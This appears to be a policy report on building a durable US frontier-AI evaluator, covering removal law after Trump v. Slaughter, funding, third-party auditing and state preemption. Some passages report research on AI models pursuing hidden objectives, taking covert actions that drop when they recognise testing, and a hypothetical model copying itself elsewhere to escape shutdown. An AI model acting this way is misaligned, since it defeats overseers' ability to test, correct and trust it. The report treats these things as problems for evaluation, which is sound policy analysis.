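In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners without accusing them of misconduct. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her in *Trump v. Slaughter* by six votes to three and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to dismiss anyone who uses it. They considered the FTC to be using executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies. The three dissenters answered that the Constitution contains nothing about removal and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887.

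The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently on the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reads that decision as upholding protection for the Reserve's governors because of the institution's distinct history. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes a narrower ruling that the administration had not let Lisa Cook argue her case before firing her. According to Texas Standard, the vote was five to four, and Cook keeps her job while the lower courts finish the case. A new AI regulator could not rely on the Reserve's history under either reading.

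Congress probably can't limit the president's power to remove the head of an agency that licenses models or fines developers. It has a better chance of protecting the head of an evaluator that only tests and reports, because *Slaughter* left room for bodies that exercise no executive power. The Court said that an agency exercises executive power when it executes a congressional mandate against private parties. Testing models that companies submit voluntarily hardly fits that description. Compulsory testing comes closer, but Congress could let the Secretary of Commerce compel companies to submit their models and limit the evaluator to examining them and publishing the results.

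Congress could also put the evaluator in the legislative branch, alongside the Government Accountability Office, whose head serves a 15-year term and cannot be fired by the president. An evaluator there could not enforce the law, because the Supreme Court held in 1986 that Congress may not give executive functions to an official it can remove. Congress could also stop funding the evaluator, as it did with the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA).

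A third possibility is to protect a more junior official from removal. CAISI's director answers to the Secretary of Commerce, and the Court has twice allowed Congress to limit the removal of such "inferior officers". *Slaughter* did not decide whether those precedents survive. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the ruling's language could give the president direct control over virtually all federal employees. A clause protecting CAISI's director is still worth including, but the rest of the design should work without it.

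The Congressional Research Service also suggests procedural limits, such as a quorum or a supermajority vote. On a five-member commission split three to two between the parties, a four-vote rule would give the minority a say in every decision. The rule could also paralyse the agency, which would help a president who wants it to do nothing. After Trump fired a member of the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board lacked a quorum for most of the year.

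Congress could reduce this problem by requiring four votes to weaken a safety standard but only a simple majority to tighten one. If a president fired both opposing members, the remaining three could not repeal a standard until the Senate confirmed replacements. Courts have not ruled on a one-way rule like this since *Slaughter*. The rule would not make anyone enforce the standard, but it would keep the standard in force for a later administration.

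### Technical rules after *Loper Bright*

The end of judicial deference in *Loper Bright* (2024) makes it harder for a regulator to update its rules by reinterpreting its statute. Under the old doctrine, an agency could adopt a new reasonable reading of a vague term when circumstances changed, sometimes even after a court had accepted a different one. Now a court decides the term's single best meaning, and the agency is then generally bound by it.

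Suppose a statute tells developers to report "loss of control" without defining it, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act does. In 2028 a judge might decide that the phrase covers only a model that its developer cannot shut down. Two years later, the more serious problem might be models that obey a shutdown order but have already copied themselves elsewhere. The agency could not reinterpret the phrase to cover those models, so it would need Congress to amend the law.

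The remedy is to give the agency the power to define the term. Under *Loper Bright*, judges must respect a statute that clearly delegates a choice, as long as the agency stays within the limits Congress set and gives good reasons. Congress could write into the bill that the Secretary "shall define loss of control by rule", list what the definition must cover at a minimum, and allow revisions as capabilities change. Courts still tend to accept technical findings if the agency explains them well, so a regulator is fairly free to decide how to measure a model's ability to evade monitoring.

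Old rules have also become easier to challenge in court. In *Corner Post* (2024), the Court held that the usual six-year limit for suing over a rule starts when the rule first harms the company suing, not when the agency issues it. A laboratory founded in 2035 could therefore challenge a standard from 2028. An AI regulator will need lawyers and good records to defend its rules for as long as they last, which is another reason to give it a stable staff.

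### How the AI proposals compare

| Design | Legal basis | Leadership | Funding | Hiring powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI today | No founding statute | Director chosen by the Secretary of Commerce | $10 million appropriation; about $15 million with a loan | No special powers of its own |
| House Science Committee's bill | Statute that expires after five years | Director chosen by the Secretary | $20 million a year authorized | Up to 15 experts outside normal pay scales |
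| OpenAI's blueprint | Permanent statute | Director reports to the Secretary or another senior Cabinet official | "Sufficient", with no sum | Fast hiring and competitive pay, plus temporary tours of duty |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Statute that creates the post in a definition | Under Secretary, whom the Secretary can appoint | Registration fees only | None specified |
| UK AI Security Institute | No founding statute; part of a ministry | Chosen by the government | About $80 million a year | Technical pay above usual civil service rates |

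The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts would also put their regulators in the Commerce Department. Under all of these American designs, the president could replace the evaluator's head through the Secretary. After *Slaughter*, that is partly unavoidable for a regulator, but a body that only tests could be designed differently. The British institute has no firmer legal footing than CAISI, and its strength comes from money and political support that a future government could withdraw.

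Funding is the widest gap. The House committee's $20 million would be about a quarter of the British budget. The draft Great American AI Act implied about $100 million, on Khan's reading, which would exceed the British budget. But both figures are authorizations, which don't guarantee money. OTA stayed authorized for decades after it lost its funding. Congress could appropriate several years' money in advance to protect an evaluator from a single bad budget year, but a later Congress could still cancel it. In July 2025, Congress cancelled $1.1 billion that had been approved two years ahead for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting.

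An endowment would be harder to take away. The Technology Policy Institute's *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* proposes a private research body with about 14 resident scholars and a budget of $12 million a year, partly on the grounds that bodies inside government are politically fragile. Covering that budget by spending 4% of an endowment each year would require an endowment of $300 million. The body would study institutions and incentives without access to companies' models, so it could not replace CAISI, but it could keep some expertise together if CAISI collapsed.

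The House bill would allow only fifteen specially paid experts, or about five each for cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of control. OpenAI would allow many more, but temporary staff take their knowledge with them when they leave. Career employees were among the main supporters of the 1990s purchasing reforms, and an agency that evaluates AI will need a permanent core of them even if visiting researchers do much of the most advanced testing.

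### Lasting and adapting

OpenAI wants institutions that can "learn, experiment, incorporate new evidence, and update standards over time". Khan agrees with the goal but warns that an agency that can keep changing its standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party it deals with, which here would usually be a developer. Binding rules normally require a public comment process, which makes capture harder and lets companies plan, but OpenAI's blueprint leaves it out.

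A significant rule often takes more than a year to make, while frontier developers release new models every few months. Exempting an AI regulator from the rulemaking process could let it tighten a test in a month, but it could then loosen the test just as quickly under the next president. The delay may frustrate a new safety agency, but it may also protect the agency's rules years later, as it did with the airbag rule.

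Congress could let an AI regulator add an urgent test immediately, such as one for a newly discovered way around safeguards, but require the full rulemaking process to keep that test or to weaken any existing rule. Workplace safety law has a similar emergency power. If workers face a grave danger, the government can issue an emergency standard that takes effect at once, and it is then supposed to complete a permanent rule within six months. The AI regulator's emergency power would need clear limits, because courts have blocked several emergency workplace standards, including the 2021 rule on Covid vaccination and testing for large employers.

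Periodic review keeps rules current without putting them at risk of expiring. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main air quality standards every five years. The agency is often late, but the old standard stays in force, and outsiders can sue to make the agency finish its review. For AI the interval would have to be much shorter, perhaps a year for test methods and two or three years for the thresholds that determine which models the law covers.

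An expiry date is riskier because the agency's supporters have to pass a law to keep it, instead of its opponents having to pass one to abolish it. If each renewal had an 80% chance of passing, an agency that needed renewal every five years would have about a 51% chance of surviving the first three. The federal programme that inspected high-risk chemical plants for security against terrorism lapsed in July 2023. The House had voted overwhelmingly to extend it, but one senator's objection held up the bill before the deadline.

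Supporters of the House committee's five-year limit can argue that nobody knows what AI oversight should look like in 2032, and that a deadline makes Congress reconsider it. That is a good argument for letting particular duties expire, such as a compute threshold that may soon be obsolete, but a weak one for letting the testing body expire, since Congress will need its evidence to decide what comes next. A compulsory report to Congress in the fourth year would prompt the same review, and the country would still have an evaluator if Congress then did nothing.

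### When the president is hostile

Legal protection from dismissal no longer works for the head of a regulator, and requiring Senate confirmation helps less than it seems to, because a president can often install an acting head without it. Funding an agency outside the yearly appropriations process protects it only partly. The CFPB was funded this way, but its money depended on a request from its director, whom the president could choose. A statute for an AI evaluator could remove that weakness by requiring a fixed sum to be transferred to the agency automatically on a fixed date.

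Specific duties have held up better in court. After Hurricane Katrina, Congress barred the Department of Homeland Security from substantially reducing the functions of its Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). In September 2026 a federal judge relied on those protections to rule that the department's plan to halve FEMA's staff was unlawful (Los Angeles Times, *Federal judge rules Trump administration plan for 50% FEMA staffing cuts was unlawful*, 2026). Congress could similarly bar the Secretary of Commerce from cutting CAISI's testing below a stated level or moving its staff elsewhere. A number would be easier to enforce than a word like "substantially", so the law might, for example, require CAISI to evaluate every covered model and publish a result within 60 days.

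Somebody must also be able to sue when the agency ignores a duty. A company waiting for approval could easily show a court that delay was harming it. An ordinary citizen worried about a catastrophe probably could not show such harm, and a developer free to release an untested model would have no reason to sue. States could have a stronger claim if the statute entitled them to CAISI's findings, just as the CFPB's complaint data gave attorneys general a reason to defend that agency.

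Courts are slow, however, and skilled staff leave before a ruling comes. FEMA had lost thousands of employees before the judge ruled, even though the department never fully carried out its plan. AI evaluators can leave more easily than most civil servants, because the companies they test would pay them far more. Congress could let CAISI offer retention bonuses and multiyear contracts, and require it to keep its test methods and past results in a form that new staff could use. A later administration would then have to rebuild the team, but could continue the earlier research.

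## Who should test the models, and who should pay

Even a well-protected agency can act only on the test results it receives. A developer can hire its own outside tester, a regulator can assign a licensed private one, or government employees can run the tests.

| | Developer hires the tester | Regulator assigns a licensed tester | Government tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Whatever the contract allows | Whatever the law requires | Whatever the law requires, plus classified information |
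| Expertise | Tester can pay market salaries | Tester can pay market salaries if fees are high enough | Government pay limits recruitment |
| Speed | Can start immediately | Must wait for licensing rules | Depends on staff and clearances |
| Cost | Developer pays directly | Developers pay into a common fund, or taxpayers pay | Taxpayers pay, or developers pay fees |
| Likeliest route to capture | Tester fears losing a client | Companies lobby over licences and assignments | Politicians apply pressure, or staff hope for jobs in industry |

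Whether a developer can stop paying a tester whose findings it dislikes matters much more than how much the testing costs. If fifteen evaluations a year cost $5 million each and five developers split the total equally, each would pay $15 million, which is very little for a company with billions in revenue.

### Testers whom the developer pays

Developers still do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran and funded them. Developers ran 68% of them internally, leaving about two outside evaluations per system card. The same few outside groups appear repeatedly, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate. The count covers only what companies and evaluators disclose.

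Outside testers may also have little control over the final report. Google DeepMind pays its external testers for their time and lets them choose their methods, but its own staff rate the severity of the results and write the reports, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). OpenAI supports assessors in publishing detailed work after a review for confidentiality and accuracy. Checking for confidentiality is reasonable, but checking for accuracy is riskier because a company may see an unwelcome interpretation as a mistake.

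Evaluators have tried to set some limits themselves. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that in 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum proposed minimum conditions on access, recusal and outcome-based pay. None of this shows that an AI evaluator has softened a report to keep a client, but researchers have measured how often auditors do so in another industry.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit yearly environmental audits. The plants chose and paid their auditors. The state barred auditors from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, and they could lose their certification for a false report. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that often cost around 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

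Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed about half in a new system for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
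- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, often just below it. The new system made such false reports 80% less likely. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the incentives changed firms' behaviour rather than simply attracting more honest firms.

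Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as 28%. Nearly all of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was below 1.5 times the limit.

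The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each one. Paying auditors for accuracy probably had some effect of its own, because reported pollution jumped when it began. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the changes cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state.

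### What carries over to AI

The conflict of interest may well be worse in AI, because an evaluator that offends one of five developers may lose a fifth of its market, whereas an auditor in Gujarat could look for work at hundreds of other plants. Paying evaluators from a common fund would remove much of the pressure to please developers. Random assignment would also help, even if only three evaluators qualified, because a developer could not dismiss the one it was assigned.

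An evaluator's tests are in one way easier to repeat than a pollution reading. A factory's emissions change from day to day, but a developer can preserve the exact version of a model for a second team to test. CAISI could repeat a random fifth of private evaluators' tests with far fewer staff than it would need to run them all itself.

Paying evaluators for accuracy works for questions with a clear answer, such as whether a model's filters stop a particular request. It works badly for a judgment that the overall risk of catastrophe is low, because nobody knows the true risk. The payments might then reward evaluators for guessing what the second team would think.

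A regulator could test evaluators by giving them a model with a known flaw. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. Four teams are a small sample, but the result suggests that access can matter as much as skill. Exercises like this could support Anthropic's proposal that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign highly rated ones, particularly in high-stakes cases.

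Even if Congress copied every feature of Gujarat's audits, honest reports might do little to change companies' behaviour without penalties. Gujarat's plants cut pollution mainly where the regulator was likely to punish them. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a company could perhaps keep selling a model after an adverse report if the danger was not imminent.

### Aviation and the Boeing 737 MAX

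Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed testing in the style of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), according to Khan. But the FAA leaves much of the checking to the companies it regulates. The FAA explains that under its Organization Designation Authorization programme, a unit of the manufacturer's own employees can do certification work on the agency's behalf.

These employees know the aircraft better than an outsider would, and the agency has too few people to replace them. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Aviation Administration Oversight of Boeing* lists heavy reliance on delegation and trouble recruiting and keeping inspectors among the obstacles to effective oversight. A government that approved AI models but could not hire enough testers might depend on developers' staff in the same way.

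Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In each crash, new flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. In 2020 Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that Boeing employees acting for the FAA had sometimes failed to pass on important safety information. One of them raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 about faulty sensor data and repeated activation of the software but did not tell the FAA.

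The committee's staff also described cases in which FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own experts, so having a government employee do the testing would not have been enough. In a simulator, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software, a delay the pilot found "catastrophic". Boeing knew this, but no rule required it to tell the FAA.

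That report came from one party's staff, but the Department of Transportation's inspector general also found in 2021 that Boeing's delegated staff were not independent enough. The FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, partly because its guidance dealt poorly with new technology in an existing aircraft model. AI oversight could fail in a similar way if a developer added long-term memory or new tools to an approved model and described the change as too small to need another evaluation.

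Congress kept delegation but tightened it in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each member of a manufacturer's certification unit and appoint safety advisers to work with them, and supervisors who pressure them can face civil penalties, according to Business Traveler USA's *Congress Passes FAA Management Reform*. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* adds that the law forbids giving these employees work that conflicts with their certification duties.

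Reports of undue pressure at Boeing continued after the reform, according to a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee. Even so, in September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some aircraft, with the company and the agency issuing them in alternate weeks. This arrangement could work rather like Gujarat's repeat readings. If FAA inspectors kept finding faults that Boeing's missed, the agency would have evidence that delegation was failing.

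The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the company rather than rely on the company's own employees to act for the government. The evaluators would have a view of the work similar to those employees', but the developer could not withhold their pay or promotion.

### Whether government could test five developers directly

Khan argues that the United States may not need a private testing industry. The federal government uses accredited private assessors to check the security of cloud computing services because there are too many services for officials to check themselves, but there are only about five frontier AI developers. Khan thinks government testers could start sooner than a new private industry, work more easily with classified information and avoid the conflict of interest that arises when a company pays its assessor.

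The number of developers understates the amount of testing needed. If each of the five developers released three models a year, made four important updates and used two unreleased models internally, testers would have 45 systems to examine. Khan accepts that the volume could grow this way and that a mix of government and private testing would then be reasonable.

Direct testing seems most practical for the weapons and hacking abilities of major new models, where the number of tests is manageable. Britain's AI Security Institute has shown that public employees can find vulnerabilities in the leading models. Continuous checks on a company's monitoring and internal use would need many more people.

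Government testing also replaces commercial pressure with political pressure. A federal tester does not need a developer's business, but White House officials stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments simply by telling it not to. They would have found it harder to silence several private evaluators with a legal duty to publish.

### The case for competing evaluators

In a 2023 paper, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets." The government would set required results, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator. The regulators would compete to develop better and cheaper methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to achieve the required results.

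Competition among testers could reduce the damage from one tester's blind spots, but only if their methods differ. Suppose each tester finds 60% of serious flaws, so a single government tester misses 40%. Two testers together miss only 16% if their mistakes are unrelated, but still miss 40% if they use the same methods and overlook the same flaws.

A private profession could also have other customers. A commentary in Fortune (2026) suggests that independent verification would let insurers cover frontier AI risks, which they struggle to assess without a trusted outside source. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) favours private auditors with deep access partly because governments might lack the expertise and agility to do everything themselves.

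The weakness in Hadfield and Clark's design is that companies choose their regulator. Credit rating agencies competed for business from the banks whose securities they rated, and before the 2008 financial crisis they gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed. Anthropic calls the equivalent danger in AI "evaluator shopping".

The government would also struggle to judge private regulators by their results. If weak oversight left a 2% chance of catastrophe each year, the country would still have about an 82% chance of avoiding one for ten years, so a bad regulator could appear successful and keep its licence for a decade. The government would learn much more by repeating evaluators' tests and planting flaws for them to find. Evaluators could then compete for good ratings and more government assignments instead of trying to please developers.

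### Constitutional limits on private regulators

Congress can let a private body help regulate other companies, but a public agency must have real control over it. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. In 1940 it upheld a different coal law, under which producers could propose prices but a federal commission made the final decision.

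Courts still disagree about how much control the government must keep over a private body that helps it regulate. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA, the private body that polices stockbrokers, probably could not expel a firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision. A year later the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy programme in which a private company helps to calculate the charges, because the Federal Communications Commission sets the final amount.

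The FRONTIER Act looks fairly safe under these precedents because verification organizations would report their findings and public officials would decide whether to suspend a model. The MONITOR Act should survive too, as long as the regulator reviews the private assessment and can reject it.

Anthropic's framework could face a harder legal challenge if Congress chose the option that stops the agency from acting on its own view of the risk, because a private evaluator's finding could then determine whether the government had a case. The agency would still choose whether to act, and Congress could require it to persuade a judge, which would probably be enough for the law to survive. Congress could make the law safer from challenge by letting the agency reject a finding it considered badly reasoned, even if the agency could not make an adverse finding of its own.

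These limits also restrict how much private evaluators can help Congress get around *Trump v. Slaughter*. The president can't fire a private evaluator the way he can fire an agency head, but an evaluator that issued binding orders would exercise government power without public control.

### How many evaluators exist, and what they can see

Nobody can give a meaningful count of qualified evaluators, because no federal licence yet defines the qualifications. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, described the field as young, with few third-party organisations. Well-known ones include METR and Apollo Research. The six companies in the White House Accord have each promised to hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026, so several may want the same evaluators at once.

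Access to models is also scarce. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, warned that outside evaluators already faced significant constraints and that stricter security would make access harder to get. A tester with a model's weights can examine it more thoroughly, but might leak them or have them stolen. Researchers for RUSI, a British security think tank, consulted 39 experts and produced a matrix that matches kinds of access with their risks (RUSI 2026).

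Evaluators could work on the developer's own secure computers, which would keep the weights in one place. But the developer might then see the test questions and train its next model to answer them. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it neither logs nor keeps what external testers type or what the model answers, unless the testers agree to share it. An assigned evaluator would need the same protection by law, and there would need to be a way to check that the company complied.

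### Tests for loss of control and self-improvement

Loss of control and recursive self-improvement, which still have no accepted tests, are hard to measure for different reasons.

A loss-of-control test looks for behaviour that may be rare. If an evaluator runs 1,000 trials and sees no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. If users gave the model a million similar tasks a day, that rate would mean 3,000 failures a day. Even this calculation assumes the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

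In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model to stop taking covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or hiding information. The rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model also became more likely to recognise that it was being tested, which the researchers found made covert actions less common, so the true improvement may be smaller than the figures suggest. Tests can also overstate the danger, because a model that believes it is in a simulation may take risks that it would avoid in the real world. Tests can provide good evidence of a problem but much weaker evidence of safety.

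Testing the model alone is not enough to assess recursive self-improvement. If AI makes half of a company's research work 100 times faster but leaves the other half unchanged, the whole process becomes only about twice as fast, because people still have to do the slow half. If AI then takes over the slow half too, research could suddenly speed up even though the model's score on a coding test had barely moved. An evaluator would need the company's own records of how long experiments take, which tasks still need people and how quickly each new model improves on the last, because a few weeks' access to a finished model would not provide these figures.

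### Who writes the tests

One organisation can write a test and another can run it. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* sets out four options for writing tests: government agencies can write them themselves, work with contractors, or give grants to outside organisations, or AI companies can write them. Government laboratories are the obvious choice to write tests that involve secret weapons information. Companies know which of their internal systems could fail, but they also benefit from tests that their models can pass.

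*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that tests should be treated as a public good, publicly funded and legally protected from the companies being evaluated. It also recommends that public institutes pay experts properly to write difficult questions. This seems right for any test that can block a model. A private evaluator has little reason to spend heavily on a test that its competitors can copy, and a developer that supplied the test would be helping to decide how its own model is judged.

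Khan notes that even with public funding, the agency that awards grants shapes which methods and assessors grow, and it might quietly favor those that suit industry. Delay is also a risk. Scott Wallsten of the Technology Policy Institute cites work by the economist Steven Callander that describes regulation of a new industry as a race, in which policymakers need time to learn but the industry uses that time to gain political power. Companies' own tests could become the standard simply because nobody else had written any.

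### Staff who move between companies and government

Almost everyone who has tested the most advanced models has worked for a developer, an evaluator that depends on developers, or one of a few public institutes. Paul Christiano, who led safety work at the US AI Safety Institute from 2024, had worked at OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in 2025 and joined Anthropic. Neither move is evidence of bias, and Khan considers such movement nearly unavoidable.

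Federal ethics rules already address part of the problem. They generally bar employees from matters involving a former employer for a year, and a criminal law bars them from matters that affect companies whose shares they own. CAISI could manage these recusals if its team were large enough. If three of its fifteen specialists had come from each of the five developers, twelve could still test any given model.

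The rules do less to address conflicts of interest over a tester's next job. A tester who hopes to join a developer in six months has a reason to please that developer now, but a long ban on taking such jobs could discourage good people from joining CAISI. A narrower rule could bar testers from joining a company whose model they had evaluated in the past year and provide extra pay during that period.

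Federal ethics rules do not cover private evaluators, though a law or contract can apply similar rules to them. Anthropic's framework would require evaluators to disclose their funding, shareholdings, board seats and employment, and includes cooling-off periods as a further option. Congress could make these requirements conditions of an evaluator's licence, so that an evaluator that broke them would lose the right to test frontier models.

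## Whether federal law should replace state law

Evaluators can hold developers only to enacted rules, and only states have enacted any for frontier safety. If Congress writes its own rules, it must also decide what happens to the state rules.

### What the three states require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that are very similar in scope and substance, except that Illinois also requires audits, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

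| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | The same thresholds | The same thresholds |
| What they publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | The same | The same, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit |
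| Deadline for reporting critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
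| Status in December 2026 | In force | Enacted, not yet in force | Signed July 6, 2026, not yet in force |

None of these laws lets a state stop a model. The fines are also small. For a company earning $50 billion a year, a $3 million fine is about half an hour of revenue. But Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) explains that a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework. A company that makes specific promises therefore has to keep them.

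The audit rules in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* address some of the problems that arise when developers pay their own testers. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but cannot tie the payment to the result, and neither may hold a financial interest in the other. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the state receives only a redacted report, so officials would find it hard to check whether the developer had removed too much.

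California's attorney general, who alone can sue under SB 53, does not appear to have brought a public case in the law's first eleven months. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework did not require them in that case. McGuireWoods (2025) reports that California's emergency services office will start publishing yearly anonymized summaries of incidents in 2027, which may provide better evidence.

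### Reverse federalism

Under OpenAI's "reverse federalism" proposal, Congress would adopt the rules that states have converged on and then override state laws on what OpenAI's blueprint calls "the same frontier safety risks". States could still experiment in other areas, such as protecting young people and regulating electricity.

Until Congress acts, Lehane wants states to pass matching laws, which would create a national standard in practice. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three state laws together already work as a national standard, because developers will offer their models in those states as well as everywhere else.

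Lehane also warns states against "policy creep", meaning extra provisions that differ from state to state. But states are useful as laboratories only if they try different things. If every state copies California, Congress learns that such a law can pass, but not whether a 72-hour deadline works better than a 15-day one. Illinois experimented by adding audits, but they do not start until 2028. If Congress adopted the common rules in 2027, it would do so because states had agreed on them, with little evidence that they worked.

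The phrase "the same frontier safety risks" also needs a definition. If Congress leaves the boundary between frontier safety and ordinary consumer protection vague, Khan expects years of lawsuits over it. A state law against AI-assisted fraud, for instance, might count as either if the fraud involved hacking.

### The case for one national rule

A developer normally trains one model and sells it across the country. It can switch off a feature for users in Illinois, but it can't readily train a separate model for them. One state's strict rule about training would therefore affect people in every other state, who can't vote in the elections of the state that made it. This is a good reason for anyone who wants democratic control of AI to prefer rules made by Congress, which represents people in every state.

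Conflicting rules are a bigger practical problem than duplicate ones. Sending the same incident report to three states costs a company with $500 million in revenue very little. As an example of conflict, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, cites online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Frontier developers could face a similar conflict if one state required them to publish a model's weakness promptly and another required them to keep it secret until they had fixed it. If states gained the authority to block releases, any one of them might hold up a national release.

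Lehane adds that states lack the classified systems and specialist staff to judge national security risks, and shouldn't make such decisions for the whole country. That is a sound objection to states testing AI models for weapons risks, but the three existing laws don't require states to test anything.

The number of state laws is likely to grow. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, plans to reintroduce a bill on safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblowers. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, according to Lau and colleagues. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom argues that preempting state laws gets harder the longer Congress waits, because there are more of them (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands*, 2026).

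### The case for keeping state law

Governor JB Pritzker said at the Illinois signing that Congress and the president should be passing similar laws but had been unwilling to, the Daily Herald reported. The record supports him. Federal proposals have also borrowed from state laws. Anthropic recommends a definition of catastrophic risk in line with California's, and the Great American AI Act draft uses the same thresholds for casualties and damage.

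States can also act as a second enforcer. If a president starved the federal regulator of funding, as happened to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a state attorney general could still sue under state law.

States could provide this benefit even if they all had the same rules. Under the federal children's online privacy law of 1998, state attorneys general can sue companies that break the federal rules. Congress could do the same for AI, creating one national standard with many enforcers. Shared enforcement would protect the public if a federal agency stopped bringing cases, but if the agency weakened the rules, only a separate state law would help.

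Preemption could also stop states from responding to new dangers. Fiefia thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he objects to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

### How early preemption could leave a gap

Khan's fear that Congress could preempt state laws too early is easiest to assess with a specific timeline. Suppose a federal law took effect on March 1, 2027, displaced state law immediately, and otherwise followed the timetable in the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

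1. In March 2027 the state duties end. California's law has been in force for 14 months and New York's for two.
2. That spring, the Commerce Department is still hiring staff and setting up a way to receive reports. A company that discovers a serious incident may have no federal office ready to act on it, and no state can demand the report.
3. At the end of August, the department's rules for licensing verification organizations are due. Agencies often miss such deadlines, and companies can sue over the rules.
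4. In January 2028 Illinois's audits would have begun, but the state can no longer require them.
5. In March 2028 the federal audits begin.
6. In September 2028, at the earliest, the largest developers must undergo assessment by a licensed organization.

The country would lose only about two months of audits if everything ran on time. Oversight of incidents and published reports could lapse for much longer if the new office were slow, and permanently if a later administration never got the office working.

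The loss would still be limited, because the state laws are modest and would miss many break-ins during testing. But Congress could easily avoid the gap by keeping each state duty in force until officials had started to carry out its federal equivalent.

Illinois has already written a version of this solution. Its emergency management agency must designate any federal law whose reporting and audit requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer may then declare that it will follow the federal law instead. If it breaks the federal law, it also violates the Illinois act, so the state's attorney general could sue. This removes most of the duplication and keeps the state as a second enforcer. But each state would judge equivalence for itself, and they might disagree.

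### Federal action without a statute

A valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. Butler (2025) argues in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* that a president can do neither by executive order alone. Butler directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which opposes preemption, but Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, also says that the authority ultimately lies with Congress. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

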